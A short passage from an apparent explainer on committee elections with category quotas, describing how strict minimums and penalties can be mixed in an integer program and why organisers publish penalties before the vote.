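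Lackner and Skowron note that quotas can serve as the targets in the model with several category systems, so an organisation need not treat every label the same way. The integer program can keep strict minimums for one or two labels and attach penalties to the rest. This makes it more likely that a feasible committee exists, while keeping the most important guarantees.

Organisers should publish the penalties and the list of categories before the vote. In the example with three seats, a penalty of 12 votes elects A, B and C, and a penalty of 13 elects A, C and E. Anyone who set the penalty after seeing the votes could choose between B and E.
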